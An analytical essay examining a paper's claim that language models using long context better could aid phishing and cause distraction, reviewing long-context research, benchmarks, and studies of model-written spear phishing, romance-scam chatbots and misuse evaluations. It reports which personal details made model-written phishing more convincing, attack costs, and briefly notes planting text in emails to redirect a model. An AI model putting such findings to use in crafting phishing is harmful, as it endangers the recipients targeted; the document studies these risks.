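# Phishing and distraction as risks of language models that use long context better

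## The claim and where it comes from

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. For several years researchers have worked on models that take longer inputs and use them better, so that a user can give them a whole contract, a medical record or a large body of code. In *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who are among these researchers, name two risks that success might bring: "More powerful context understanding over long ranges can fuel phishing text and distracted models". They add that this holds "especially in the phase of noisy context", where "phase" is presumably a slip for "face".

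The sentence appears in the paper's last appendix, in a "Broader Impacts Statement" that is mostly about other things. Shah and colleagues, three of them at the University of Pennsylvania and one at IBM Research, begin with benefits. They say that their training method is cheap and that small models that recall distant text well could handle long legal or medical documents, extended conversations and large codebases. They then return to a technical debate about how a model should encode the position of each piece of text. Next they note that advances in long-context modelling "could introduce risks around misuse and unintended harm", and the sentence on phishing and distraction follows. They then warn that a model may produce profanities if it learned from unfiltered text, and they advise users to audit their training data, which has no obvious bearing on phishing.

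Shah and colleagues give the claim one sentence and no argument. They cite other papers for the benefits and for the debate about position, but none for the risks. They do not explain who would write the phishing text, why that person would need a model that uses long context better, or how much better the result would be. They also do not define "distracted", and this half of the claim is odd, since one would expect a model that understands a long input better to be distracted by its irrelevant parts less often. The wording could mean that a model that uses text from further back also picks up more irrelevant material. It could also mean only that people will give such models longer and messier inputs, which is a much weaker claim because the inputs would cause the distraction, not the improved understanding.

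The paper's experiments don't settle the matter. Shah and colleagues trained a model of 152 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about a thousandth the size of GPT-3, with extra marker tokens that help it find earlier text. They tested it on four artificial tasks: recalling an item from one of several named lists, counting how often an item occurs in a marked segment, working out the parity of a row of bits, and copying a marked passage. None of these involves writing a message to anyone, so they don't test phishing. The list task comes closest to testing distraction, because every list but one is irrelevant to the question. On inputs of up to 512 tokens, the new model got 98.7% right and a comparable GPT-2 model got 3.6%, which looks like less distraction, if anything. But in this task a marker sits right beside the material that holds the answer, and real cluttered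 text has no such marker.

The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, under a new title, *Learned Meta-Tokens for Language Modeling* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). This version adds a test on old books, where the model predicted the text better than a GPT-2 baseline, and a task that requires following a chain of pointers through several lists. A new appendix mentions that language models helped with proofreading. The new version adds nothing on phishing or distraction, and its impact statement is unchanged, including the word "phase".

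### Terms

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The context is all the text available to a model when it produces the next token, and the context window is the maximum length of that text in tokens. Window sizes vary greatly. Shah and colleagues extended their model's window from 1,024 tokens, a page or two of print, to 8,192. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the commercial models in *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* (2024), had a window of 128,000 tokens, enough for a novel.

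A language model uses a mechanism called attention to give each earlier token a weight when computing the next token, and the weights sum to 1. In *Block-Recurrent Transformers*, Hutchins, Schlag and colleagues (2022) call any token beyond the reach of attention "invisible" to the model. Within that reach, the average weight per token falls as the context gets longer. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists this dilution among the reasons models fail on long inputs.

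Noisy context contains material the task does not need. For example, a user with a question about one clause of a contract might paste in the whole contract and the emails that came with it. Distraction occurs when material that should not affect a model's output makes it worse, as would happen if the emails made the answer worse.

A phishing message imitates a legitimate one to get its reader to click a link, give up credentials or send money. The link typically leads to a fake website that collects bank details, account credentials or Social Security numbers for the attacker (*From Chatbots to PhishBots?*, 2023). Attackers send much phishing in bulk, with the same text for everyone, but in spear phishing they write for one recipient and use facts about that person.

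Language models can write spear phishing emails, which are tailored to their targets, in bulk. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), a survey, describes a demonstration in which the researcher Hazell gave OpenAI's GPT models the Wikipedia articles of British members of Parliament and used them to generate personalised phishing emails addressed to 600 members. Hazell estimated that generating a thousand such emails with Anthropic's model Claude would cost $10 and take about two hours.

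### Misuse and failure

Phishing and distraction appear in the same sentence of the impact statement, but they are different kinds of risk. In phishing, the model does what its user intends, such as writing a convincing fake email for a criminal, and someone else is harmed. Distraction is a failure to serve the user, as when an irrelevant paragraph in a long report distorts the model's answer.

The large machine-learning conference NeurIPS draws the same line in the checklist that it makes authors fill in, which *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reprints. Authors should consider misuse, intentional or not, and separately the harm that arises when people use a technology as intended but it "gives incorrect results". (They should also consider harm from a technology that works correctly in its intended use, which is neither of the worries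 here.)

The distinction between phishing and distraction is less clear when a third party distracts the model on purpose, for instance by planting text in an email or web page that the model will later read. The third party is malicious, as in phishing, but for the user it is still a failure, because the model did something the user never asked for.

Phishing and distraction require different evidence. For phishing, which depends on how people respond, a natural measure is the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in a test message. Distraction can be tested without human subjects, by giving a model the same task with and without the irrelevant material and comparing the answers. The remedies also differ. A developer can hope to fix distraction by building a better model, but a better model would also be more useful to phishers.

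The two worries are somewhat in tension. A spear phisher who gives a model a lot of material about a target needs it to pick out the few facts that matter and ignore the rest, and a model that became more distractible as it got better at using long context would do this poorly. Both worries could still be right if, for example, a model got better at finding facts on request but was also misled more often by passages that merely resemble what it is looking for. That would be a fairly specific pattern, and the claim would need evidence for it.

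### Earlier forecasts

Others had connected language models with phishing before Shah and colleagues. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on its staged release of GPT-2, describes some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no significant action to misuse it. It was still difficult to get convincing template messages from GPT-2 without a good deal of human oversight.

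A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI presented GPT-3, made the most careful statement of this kind. On misuse, it mainly claims that the potential for harm grows as the quality of the generated text improves. Many harmful activities, including phishing, are limited by the need for a person who can write well enough, and a model that writes well removes that limit.

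The OpenAI researchers treated this as a risk assessment, which meant estimating likelihood as well as impact. They monitored forums where people discuss fraud and malware, and found plenty of talk about misusing language models after the release of GPT-2 in 2019, but few experiments since then and no successful deployments. They also consulted professional threat analysts about the most skilled attackers, such as state-sponsored groups, and learned of no discernible change in those groups' operations. They noted that phishing was already popular because it costs little and yields much, and that language models would probably make it cheaper still. They thought unreliability was holding attackers back, because if a disinformation bot writes nonsense one time in a hundred, a person still has to check everything it writes.

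That argument is about fluency and reliability, and context length plays no part in it. However, one reason the analysts gave for attackers' lack of interest was that methods for "targeting" or "controlling" what a model writes were at a very early stage. An attacker can arguably target a model's output better if the model can draw on a long file about one person, so the worry of Shah and colleagues could have developed from this earlier point, though they don't make the connection themselves.

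Statements from research on long context are much shorter. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) briefly notes that people could use long-range models maliciously to produce unfaithful or biased output. The study's main finding was that the two models it examined rarely used distant context, and then mostly in superficial ways such as copying rare tokens. A warning in 2021 about models that understand long context well would therefore have concerned models that hardly existed.

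In four sentences on the subject in 2022, Hutchins and colleagues wrote that language models could produce disinformation, malicious chatbots and spam. They said their own model widened the range of applications where such harm could occur, because it could potentially create longer documents than was feasible before. This argument, at least, depends partly on length. But their experiments measured how well the model predicted existing books, mathematics papers and code, and they left its performance on practical tasks to future work. As a remedy, they proposed models that can reason about text and flag malicious content.

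Two 2024 papers describe other risks. *Long-context LLMs Struggle with Long In-context Learning* has a paragraph on the danger of misinformation in politics, where "nuanced long-form content can have significant influence", and on people relying too much on automated systems. Its results are mostly about the models' weaknesses. When the task was to sort online comments by emotion from examples in the context, the best long-context model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored at most 36.5, against 58.9 for an older specialised system. *Efficient Solutions For An Intriguing Failure of LLMs* raises the possibility that people will misuse extracts from privacy policies and consumer agreements in ways that misrepresent the whole. In March 2025, six months before the meta-token paper, *L$^2$M*, a theoretical paper on how models capture long-range dependencies, named the spread of biases over longer contexts and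 "enhanced capabilities for generating persuasive misinformation". That is probably the most similar claim to the one about phishing.

Of all these works, only OpenAI's two mention phishing, and none mentions distraction by irrelevant text. The forecasts also vary a good deal, even though the technical advance is roughly the same. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, a benchmark paper, states that a systematic evaluation on synthetic tasks has no societal impact. Shah and colleagues also relied mainly on synthetic tasks but foresaw phishing, so it seems unlikely that the research itself explains the difference.

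### What conferences ask for

It seems more likely that Shah and colleagues included the passage because such discussions are customary in the field. In 2020 the NeurIPS call for papers began requiring a statement of each work's potential broader impact, covering "both positive and negative outcomes", according to the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*. By 2025 NeurIPS no longer required a section with that title, but it still told authors to consider negative effects on society and made the checklist compulsory. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews research on language processing, also expects a discussion of possible positive or negative impacts. ICLR, which accepted Shah and colleagues' paper, only encourages an ethics statement where authors feel that their paper raises such questions, so its rules do not seem to have prompted the passage.

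Impact statements are not held to a high standard of evidence. The NeurIPS checklist gives an example of a legitimate point: better generative models could help people make deepfakes for disinformation. The phishing sentence makes the same kind of claim, that an improvement could be used for harm. An author can write that in good faith, and be right, without having tested anything. The GPT-3 paper's expectation that language models would make phishing cheaper looks right, but the support comes from Hazell, who generated emails and calculated a cost of $10 per thousand. The impact statement by Shah and colleagues is an informed guess by people who know their method well, and other people's experiments are needed to test it.

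Those experiments need to test whether making better use of distant text helps a model write phishing messages that more people fall for, beyond what fluent prose or a short profile of the target already achieves. They also need to test whether irrelevant material misleads such a model more or less often than a weaker one. Finally, they need to show whether the remedies researchers have proposed fit each harm, since phishing results from a model doing what its user wants, while distraction results from a model failing to do so.

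## What it means to use long-range context better

A model that uses long-range context better may have a larger context window, so it can take in more text. It may be more sensitive to distant text, meaning that changing a passage far back in the input changes the output more. Or it may be better at selection, meaning that only the distant passages relevant to the task affect the output. Shah and colleagues do not specify which of these they meant when they warned of phishing and distraction.

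Suppose someone gives a model two years of office email and asks when the lease runs out. With a small window, the older emails don't fit. With a large window but little sensitivity, they fit, but the model answers as if they weren't there. With more sensitivity, an email from the first month can change the answer, but that email might contain the signed lease or an abandoned draft with a different date. The model also needs selection to rely on the signed lease rather than the draft.

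A model that ignored everything more than a page back could not be distracted by that text, but it also could not answer the question about the lease. If engineers increased only the model's sensitivity to earlier text, both the lease and the draft would affect its answer more. The worry about distraction is therefore plausible if "better" means more sensitive, but close to a contradiction if it means better at selecting. A phisher with a lot of information about one person would want all three improvements.

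### Larger windows

GPT-2 had a context window of 1,024 tokens in 2019, and the research models of 2021 reached 8,192. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all reached about a million. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can use at most 922,000. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and the small model Haiku 5.5, and 500,000 for Opus 4.6. AI Toolbox (2026) lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

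Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words, so a million tokens hold about 600,000 to 800,000 words. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, which would make a million tokens about 2,500 pages. Models that people can download and run themselves have smaller windows, though those of the Gemma 4 family still reach 256,000 tokens, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. The company Subquadratic announced a model with a window of four million tokens in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026).

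None of these figures measures how much of the window a model uses. In 2021, *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* tested two models, the better of which could take about 8,000 tokens. As that model was given longer stretches of old books, its predictions stopped improving overall at about 2,000 tokens. Shuffling the words in up to 6,000 tokens of the most distant text, or replacing that text with random material, made the predictions hardly any worse overall.

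The model did use distant text in some cases. It could continue a book's chapter numbers when the previous chapter title was 2,300 tokens back, and it gave the right number a lower probability when the researchers altered that title. But more context didn't always help with rare words. The study measured prediction by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. For rare words, perplexity fell from about 1,200 to 1,180 as the context grew from 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, then rose back to 1,200 as the context grew further. The researchers suggest that the additional text may have confused the model. The effect is tiny, but even a model that mostly ignored distant text may have predicted slightly worse when given more of it.

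### Sensitivity and coherence boosting

*Coherence boosting* (Whitammer, Wang and Jojic, 2021) presents a way to make a trained model more sensitive to distant text without further training. The paper appeared at the ACL conference in 2022 and covers GPT-2, GPT-3 and the conversational model DialoGPT, so it is now dated. It is still useful here because the method is a single formula, from which one can work out exactly what greater sensitivity does.

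The method runs the model twice for every next word. One run uses the full context and gives each word in the vocabulary a probability, p_full. The other run uses only the last part of the context and gives each word a second probability, p_short. In the paper's illustrations, the two combine as follows:

$$p_{\text{boosted}} \propto p_{\text{full}}^{1.5} \times p_{\text{short}}^{-0.5}$$

The sign ∝ means that the results still need to be normalised (divided by their total) so that they sum to 1 over all words.

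Whitammer and colleagues wrote a short dialogue to show the effect. One speaker introduces herself as Natasha. The other chats briefly, then asks for her name again. Her reply ends in "My name is", and the model has to predict the next word. With the full context, the model ranks "Alex" first, at 1.9%, and "Natasha" second, at 1.7%. With the short context, "Natasha" has a probability of 0.0042% and ranks 3,358th. So the model did use the introduction, which made "Natasha" about 400 times more likely, but not likely enough to rank first.

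The formula is easier to understand in a slightly different form:

$$p_{\text{full}}^{1.5} \times p_{\text{short}}^{-0.5} = p_{\text{full}} \times \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{full}}}{p_{\text{short}}}}$$

For "Natasha", the ratio under the root is 1.7 / 0.0042, or about 405, and its square root is about 20. Multiplying 1.7% by 20 gives about 34%, and normalising brings this down to 20.5%. "Alex" ends up at 2.2%. It gains so little because it is a fairly common thing to follow "My name is" whatever came before. (Working backwards from the published figures, its probability with the short context must have been about 0.5%, so its factor was just under 2.)

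The method therefore multiplies each word's probability by the square root of the factor by which the distant text had already changed it. The formula does not account for the task or for whether the distant text should matter, so the method strengthens every distant influence, relevant or not. This is an inference from the formula, and Whitammer and colleagues did not test it. If Natasha had also mentioned a colleague called Boris, and this had raised the probability of "Boris" from 0.0042% to 1.7% as well, "Boris" would get the same factor of 20, and the model would be as likely to give the wrong name as the right one.

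A less sensitive model with the same preferences would have the same problem, and boosting can also help with selection if the model already leans towards the relevant passage. If the mention of Boris had raised the probability of his name to only 0.17%, "Natasha" would have a tenfold lead before boosting and a lead of about 32 to 1 afterwards. Boosting amplifies whatever effect the distant text already has on the model's predictions, so it helps when the model weakly prefers the relevant passage and hurts when it weakly prefers an irrelevant one.

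The experiments went very well, but they couldn't have revealed whether irrelevant distant text distracts a boosted model. The main test was LAMBADA, a collection of passages whose last word people can guess from the whole passage but not from the last sentence alone. Boosting raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters from 57.3% to 73.5%, and the smallest GPT-2, when boosted, scored higher than an unboosted GPT-3 model more than twenty times its size. But LAMBADA passages are designed so that the distant text matters. Whitammer and colleagues note that the prompts people give to models are also usually coherent, or even certain to influence the output. A test of distraction would need distant text that should have no influence.

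They also tried the method on open-ended writing. They counted the tokens to which GPT-2 gave a probability of at least 20% when it had all the preceding text, but less than 5% when it had only the previous 20 tokens. These tokens depend on something further back. They made up 4.03% of the tokens in human articles and 3.62% in articles that GPT-2 continued with a standard sampling method. Mild boosting raised GPT-2's share to 3.98%, nearly the human level.

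According to the paper, models need this correction because training gives equal weight to predictions from contexts of every length, from one token up to the maximum, and distant text rarely changes the next word. The model therefore uses most of its capacity on short contexts. Larger models have more capacity, and they needed less correction. The best exponent for the short context was −0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 but only −0.2 for the largest GPT-3. Growth in model size was apparently already raising sensitivity to distant text, so boosting a current model probably wouldn't produce gains like those on LAMBADA.

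### Meta-tokens

Shah and colleagues changed the training instead. They trained a 152-million-parameter model with a modified GPT-2 design on 98 billion tokens of web text. At random positions in this text, they inserted meta-tokens, which are extra tokens with no meaning of their own. They added about one meta-token for every ten tokens of the window's length. The model reads the meta-tokens but isn't penalized for failing to predict them.

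Ordinary attention lets each meta-token take in information from the text before it. Shah and colleagues added a second kind of attention layer, in which meta-tokens can draw only on earlier meta-tokens. Because these are scattered throughout the input, information from far back can pass from one to the next without competing with the ordinary words in between. They believe that each meta-token comes to hold a compressed version of the text before it and serves as a landmark that the model can find by its content.

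After this general training, they fine-tuned the model on their artificial tasks, placing the meta-tokens deliberately. Their list-recall example asks for the third item in a list of professions. The answer is "lawyer", and a meta-token directly follows that word. A model could thus answer by finding the meta-token and copying the word before it, without reading the name of any list. The model certainly relied on the meta-tokens. When the researchers blanked out the meta-tokens' learned content, accuracy on this task fell from 86–100%, depending on the version of the model, to 4–60%.

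The proposed explanation for the method's success is "sharpening", which Shah and colleagues define through the entropy of attention:

$$H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$$

Here α_j is the weight that attention gives to token j. Entropy is highest when all tokens have equal weight and zero when one token has all the weight. For example, entropy is 2 bits for four tokens of equal weight, and about 1.36 bits if one has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each. Shah and colleagues prove that entropy falls when a meta-token adds to the score of one position, and they measured such a fall in their trained model.

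Lower entropy means that attention is more concentrated, but it could be concentrated on the wrong text. In the example with four tokens, entropy is 1.36 bits whichever token has the weight of 0.7. The proof calls the favoured position the "correct" one, but the mathematics requires only that this position already has the largest weight. Attention concentrated on the abandoned draft of the lease would be just as sharp as attention concentrated on the signed version. So sharpening is evidence that the model uses distant text more decisively, but not much evidence that it selects the right text.

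The method made long inputs more usable. The researchers extended the window to 8,192 tokens with an existing technique, YaRN, and fine-tuned the model on lists of up to that length. At about 8,000 tokens, it recalled the right item 100% of the time. Beyond the window, accuracy was still 89.0% at 10,000 tokens but dropped to 26.1% at 12,000 and 9.6% at 16,000. Perhaps more impressively, a version fine-tuned only on inputs of up to 4,000 tokens still reached 93.9% at 8,000.

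Counting how often an item occurs in a marked segment went much worse. The model that recalled an item perfectly at 8,000 tokens got only 23.8% of the counts right at that length, and no more than 33.3% at any length from 2,000 tokens up. Both tasks used the same window and markers, so being able to find a marked place in a long input evidently didn't give the model a general understanding of what was there.

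The paper shows a model that meets two of the three meanings, since it works over a longer window and draws on marked text far back in it. The paper does not test the third, selection, because the researchers did the selecting themselves when they placed the markers. It does not test phishing or distraction either.

### Effective context in 2026

A model's effective context is the length up to which it uses its context reliably, and this is often much shorter than its context window. Mai and Attia (2025) pointed out in *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard, that accepting long inputs does not mean a model handles them well, and that earlier long-context models had failed even to find a single planted sentence.

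The developers' own results from 2026 show the same gap at a much higher level. MRCR, a demanding test, uses a very long conversation in which a user asks for many poems, essays and the like, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one particular request. In the version with eight "needles", eight of the requests closely resemble one another, so the test measures selection as well as memory. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the model card for a fast, fairly cheap model, reports a score of 91.8% at 128,000 tokens and 54.0% at a million. The older Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% and 26.3%. The comparison somewhat favors the shorter length, because the result at 128,000 is an average, presumably over inputs up to that length, while the result at a million is for that length alone. Even so, a drop to 54% is large for a model whose official window is a million tokens.

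Progress within a fixed window has been fast, though. Gemini 3.5 Flash, on which Google built the 3.6 version, scored 26.6% at a million tokens. Both models could take the whole input, so the score doubled without a larger window. A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported that Flash's score at 128,000 tokens had risen to 97.0%, compared with 93.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. That card has no result for a million tokens. Small differences in these tables probably don't mean much, because Claude Sonnet 5 has 71.6% in the July card and 81.5% in the August one on what appears to be the same test.

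The length at which a model becomes unreliable also depends on the task. Subquadratic's Savant scored 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, a set of mostly artificial tasks such as finding planted facts among filler. It scored 68% on LongBench v2, which uses more realistic documents and questions. LongBench v2's inputs are shorter than four million tokens, so length can't be the reason for the lower score.

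*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, from July 2026, separates length from difficulty more cleanly. In its main task, a model reads about 128,000 tokens of random strings and has to find five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. The researchers added eight decoys, which are sequences of five with one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and either scattered them through the input or placed them close together with the target. They also tested the task on real documents, with somewhat longer sequences and inputs of up to 365,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models at high reasoning effort.

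| Text and arrangement | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, no decoys | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings, scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings, clustered decoys | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Real documents, no decoys | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real documents, scattered decoys | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Real documents, clustered decoys | 93 | 68 | 56 |

With random strings, Opus 4.6's performance fell from near-perfect to near-zero when the input included eight short decoys, even though it was no longer than before. Performance recovered completely when the same kind of decoys stood next to the target. The researchers suspect that a cluster forms a conspicuous region, which the model can find quickly and then check carefully. If so, the model could tell the target from a decoy but could not check that carefully throughout a long input.

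The main cause of failure in the benchmark was that models ran out of their allowance of 16,000 output tokens, which includes their reasoning, so the results don't show that the decoys fooled the models 99 times in 100. Models may often have still been searching when they had to stop. A larger allowance helped GPT-5.4, although its results on the harder variants always stayed well below those on the plain task. Given four times the allowance on five questions it had failed to finish, Opus 4.6 either ran out again or declined to answer after 50,000 to 60,000 tokens. Scattered decoys also did much less damage in real documents, where GPT-5.4 lost nothing and Opus 4.6 lost 12 points. All three models now have successors, and other studies test distraction by ordinary prose more directly.

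Even without decoys, token count was a poor guide to difficulty. When allowed 128,000 output tokens, GPT-5.4 found the alphabetical run 92% of the time in a 128,000-token list of about 26,000 strings. When the researchers used shorter strings to fit 60,000 into a list of the same token length, accuracy fell to 10%.

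## Why long context might make phishing more convincing

The most plausible argument that Shah and colleagues could have given for their claim about phishing has four premises:

1. A phishing message is more convincing when it fits its recipient.
2. The facts that make it fit are spread over a lot of text.
3. A model that uses long-range context better will find more of those facts and use them well.
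4. Finding and using those facts was what held attackers back.

The argument depends on all four. For instance, if a few lines about the recipient are enough to make a phishing message convincing, older models with small context windows could already write one.

### Messages that fit their recipient

In two studies from 2026, people judged phishing emails written by language models. Both studies measured opinions and intentions rather than the clicks measured in field experiments, because neither sent anything to a real inbox.

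For *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 working adults in the United States. Participants gave their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, the first name of a coworker, and a short description of a project the two shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was, from 0 to 100, and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

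| What the model knew | Average convincingness | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also coworker and project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

More detail made the emails more convincing, though only the highest level of detail clearly differed from the lowest in the share of people who would open the link. The effect was also fairly small. An email based only on the employer's name scored 56.6, and all the other details about the person added less than eight points.

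The gain at the highest level seems to depend on how the model used the facts. In 300 of the 358 emails at that level, a named person mentioned the recipient's coworker, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of these. Calculated from the published figures, the share for the other 58 emails was about 21%, although the model had the same kinds of facts for all 358. The model chose the sender, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

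Details could also make an email less convincing. Of participants' 329 comments about how well an email matched their work, 109 were negative. One email asked a participant to bring lesson plans ("I don't do lesson plans"), and another referred to an events team that didn't exist. Of 62 comments on the choice of channel, 58 were negative, for example because the request would normally come through Microsoft Teams. GPT-4o had to guess any details the participant hadn't provided. These mismatches are arguably the study's best support for the worry about long context, since a year of an office's real email would show which teams exist and how people there ask for things. Francia and colleagues didn't test a model with access to such email.

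In the other study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) sampled 200 public Instagram accounts and collected up to 20 recent posts from each. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.3, wrote 17,916 phishing emails based on these posts. The researchers compared these emails with real phishing emails from a database run by APWG, an anti-phishing organisation.

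They then showed a small selection of the emails to 70 people in the United States who were not the intended targets. Each participant saw three phishing emails, either all model-written or all real, and two genuine emails from the archives of the energy company Enron. On a scale from 1 to 5, average suspicion was 2.75 for the model-written phishing and 4.44 for the real phishing. Participants who saw the model-written phishing were slightly more suspicious of the genuine emails, at an average of 3.11.

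Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to the social media context, and less to fluency. They had a panel of language models judge the emails on several qualities. The panel found personalisation in 75–92% of the model-written emails, depending on the model that wrote them, and in 8.6% of the real ones. The gaps were smaller for some other qualities, such as a specific call to action. However, the panel also found natural language in practically all the model-written emails and only 51% of the real ones. The researchers omit this 49-point gap from their argument, although natural language was their most direct measure of fluency. They also had no group of fluent but impersonal emails, which would have separated the two explanations.

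Comparing the model-written emails with each other is more informative because they were all fluent. Participants were less suspicious of emails they rated as more personalised (a correlation of −0.49). Personalisation was weak in seven of the ten most suspicious emails but only two of the ten least suspicious. The same people gave both ratings, though, so a good overall impression of an email may have affected both. They also couldn't know whether the personal details were true, so they could judge only whether an email looked personal, not whether it fit its recipient.

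The first premise is probably true, then, but these studies don't show a large effect from personal detail alone.

### How much text an attacker needs

A phisher could put public information about the target, such as posts or a biography, in a model's context. They could also include an earlier email thread, so that the model's message appears to continue a real exchange, or samples of someone's writing, so that the model can imitate that person. Or they could use the model to hold a long conversation with the victim, which requires keeping track of what both sides have said.

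The estimates below use Google's conversion between words and tokens. The table also includes a whole mailbox as an extreme case of the second use.

| Material | Assumed amount | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts | 15 posts of 100 words | 1,900–2,500 |
| Email thread | 20 emails of 200 words | 5,000–6,700 |
| Writing samples | 75 emails of 200 words | 19,000–25,000 |
| One week of chat | 210–350 messages of 10–30 words | 2,600–17,500 |
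| Three months of chat | 2,700–4,500 messages of 10–30 words | 34,000–225,000 |
| Whole mailbox | 10,000 emails of 200 words | 2.5–3.3 million |

The number of posts is the maximum Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues thought an attacker would need. The 75 writing samples and the pace of the chat also come from published studies, while the other amounts are round guesses.

The posts and the email thread would fit into the 8,192-token window of the small model that Shah and colleagues trained. The writing samples and the week of chat would fit easily into GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token window. Several months of busy chat might need more than that, and a whole mailbox is too big even for a million-token window.

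Actual inputs can be even smaller. When Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues measured costs, the average input, including the instructions, was between 521 and 611 tokens, depending on the model. In *Engineered Persuasion*, the instructions and personal details totaled a few hundred words.

It is less clear whether more text would have helped. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues chose 10 to 15 posts per person because later posts added little entropy, which here reflects how much information the words carry. Entropy rose steeply over the first three posts and had almost stopped rising by the tenth. But each further post still added about 0.6 new names of people, organisations, places and the like, with no sign of levelling off. The results with the coworker suggest that one name can matter a lot in a phishing email, and entropy doesn't measure that. The researchers collected at most 20 posts per person,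 so we can't tell from their data whether a hundredth post would have been useful.

The second premise is therefore false for a basic spear phishing email, which needs only a few facts. It is more plausible for an attacker who has stolen a mailbox and wants to find the best pretext among thousands of exchanges.

### Finding the facts and using them

An attacker with a stolen mailbox can search it without a model that reads everything at once. Ordinary search can find the emails that mention a payment, and a model can summarise the mailbox in pieces. Some attackers must already work this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. One gigabyte of plain text is more than 200 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window over 200 times. Much of the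 stolen data presumably wasn't text, but no model could have read it all at once.

Search is limited because the attacker has to know what to look for. A model with the whole correspondence in its context might find a connection between two emails that nobody would have thought to search for. The third premise is strongest here, but neither of the 2026 studies gave a model enough material to test it.

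The models in the social media study used only a small part of the information they had. A person's posts contained eight or nine distinct names on average, but an email typically used only one or two details specific to that person. This was partly by design, since each email was meant to build on one aspect of the person's life, such as a hobby or a location. The emails contained between 17 and 50 names, most of which the model had invented. Even with so few real details, the emails aroused little suspicion.

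In the position paper *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation*, Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh (2025) warn that criminals could impersonate specific people at scale using small amounts of their writing. They explicitly link the imitation of a person's writing style to long context, noting that growing context windows allow more personalisation because the input can include profiles of the writer and the recipient along with writing samples. This is close to what Shah and colleagues claim.

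But Iofinova and colleagues also report that fine-tuning works better. This means training the model further on the person's emails, so the samples don't need to be in its context. They cite experiments with an email assistant called Panza, in which fine-tuning gave much better imitations than putting samples in the input, even when the model that read the samples was stronger. On one standard measure of similarity, a model fine-tuned on about 75 emails matched models trained on hundreds. Human judges thought more than half of the fine-tuned model's emails were genuine, even though the researchers had primed them to be suspicious. The model was small enough to run on a laptop.

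Those experiments are from early 2025 at the latest, and current models may well imitate better from samples alone. If so, long context would let attackers skip the training, which would make impersonation more convenient but not newly possible.

Long conversations seem the most natural use for long context, though the best available experiment did not use it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks or months gaining a victim's trust before asking for money. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted by text with two partners, a person and a program that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages. The volunteers thought both were people. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18%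 (four people). The volunteers also trusted the program more.

The program started each day with summaries of the previous days and the last 20 messages in its context, rather than the week's full conversation, and added new messages as they came. This led to predictable mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself again, but the volunteers readily accepted excuses like "I am so forgetful today". Better use of long context would presumably have prevented these mistakes, though they seem to have done little damage.

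The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better. A week is also short compared with a real scam. Over several months, summaries would lose more detail, and a victim about to send money might be less forgiving of a partner who forgot their name.

### What has held attackers back

The fourth premise is the weakest, because the available evidence mostly points to other obstacles.

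One is refusal. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for the UK government's AI Security Institute. The tasks covered romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. In each task, a model received 12 fixed requests in a row, which went from planning the crime to contacting the victim to operating at a larger scale. The requests were openly criminal in one version and had an innocent pretext, such as security research, in the other.

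Another model graded the answers from 1 to 6 on whether a criminal could use the material directly and, separately, on whether the answer offered more than a web search would. A score of 1 meant a refusal or no answer, and 2 meant something generic. Of 20,088 answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 on the first scale and 67.5% did on the second.

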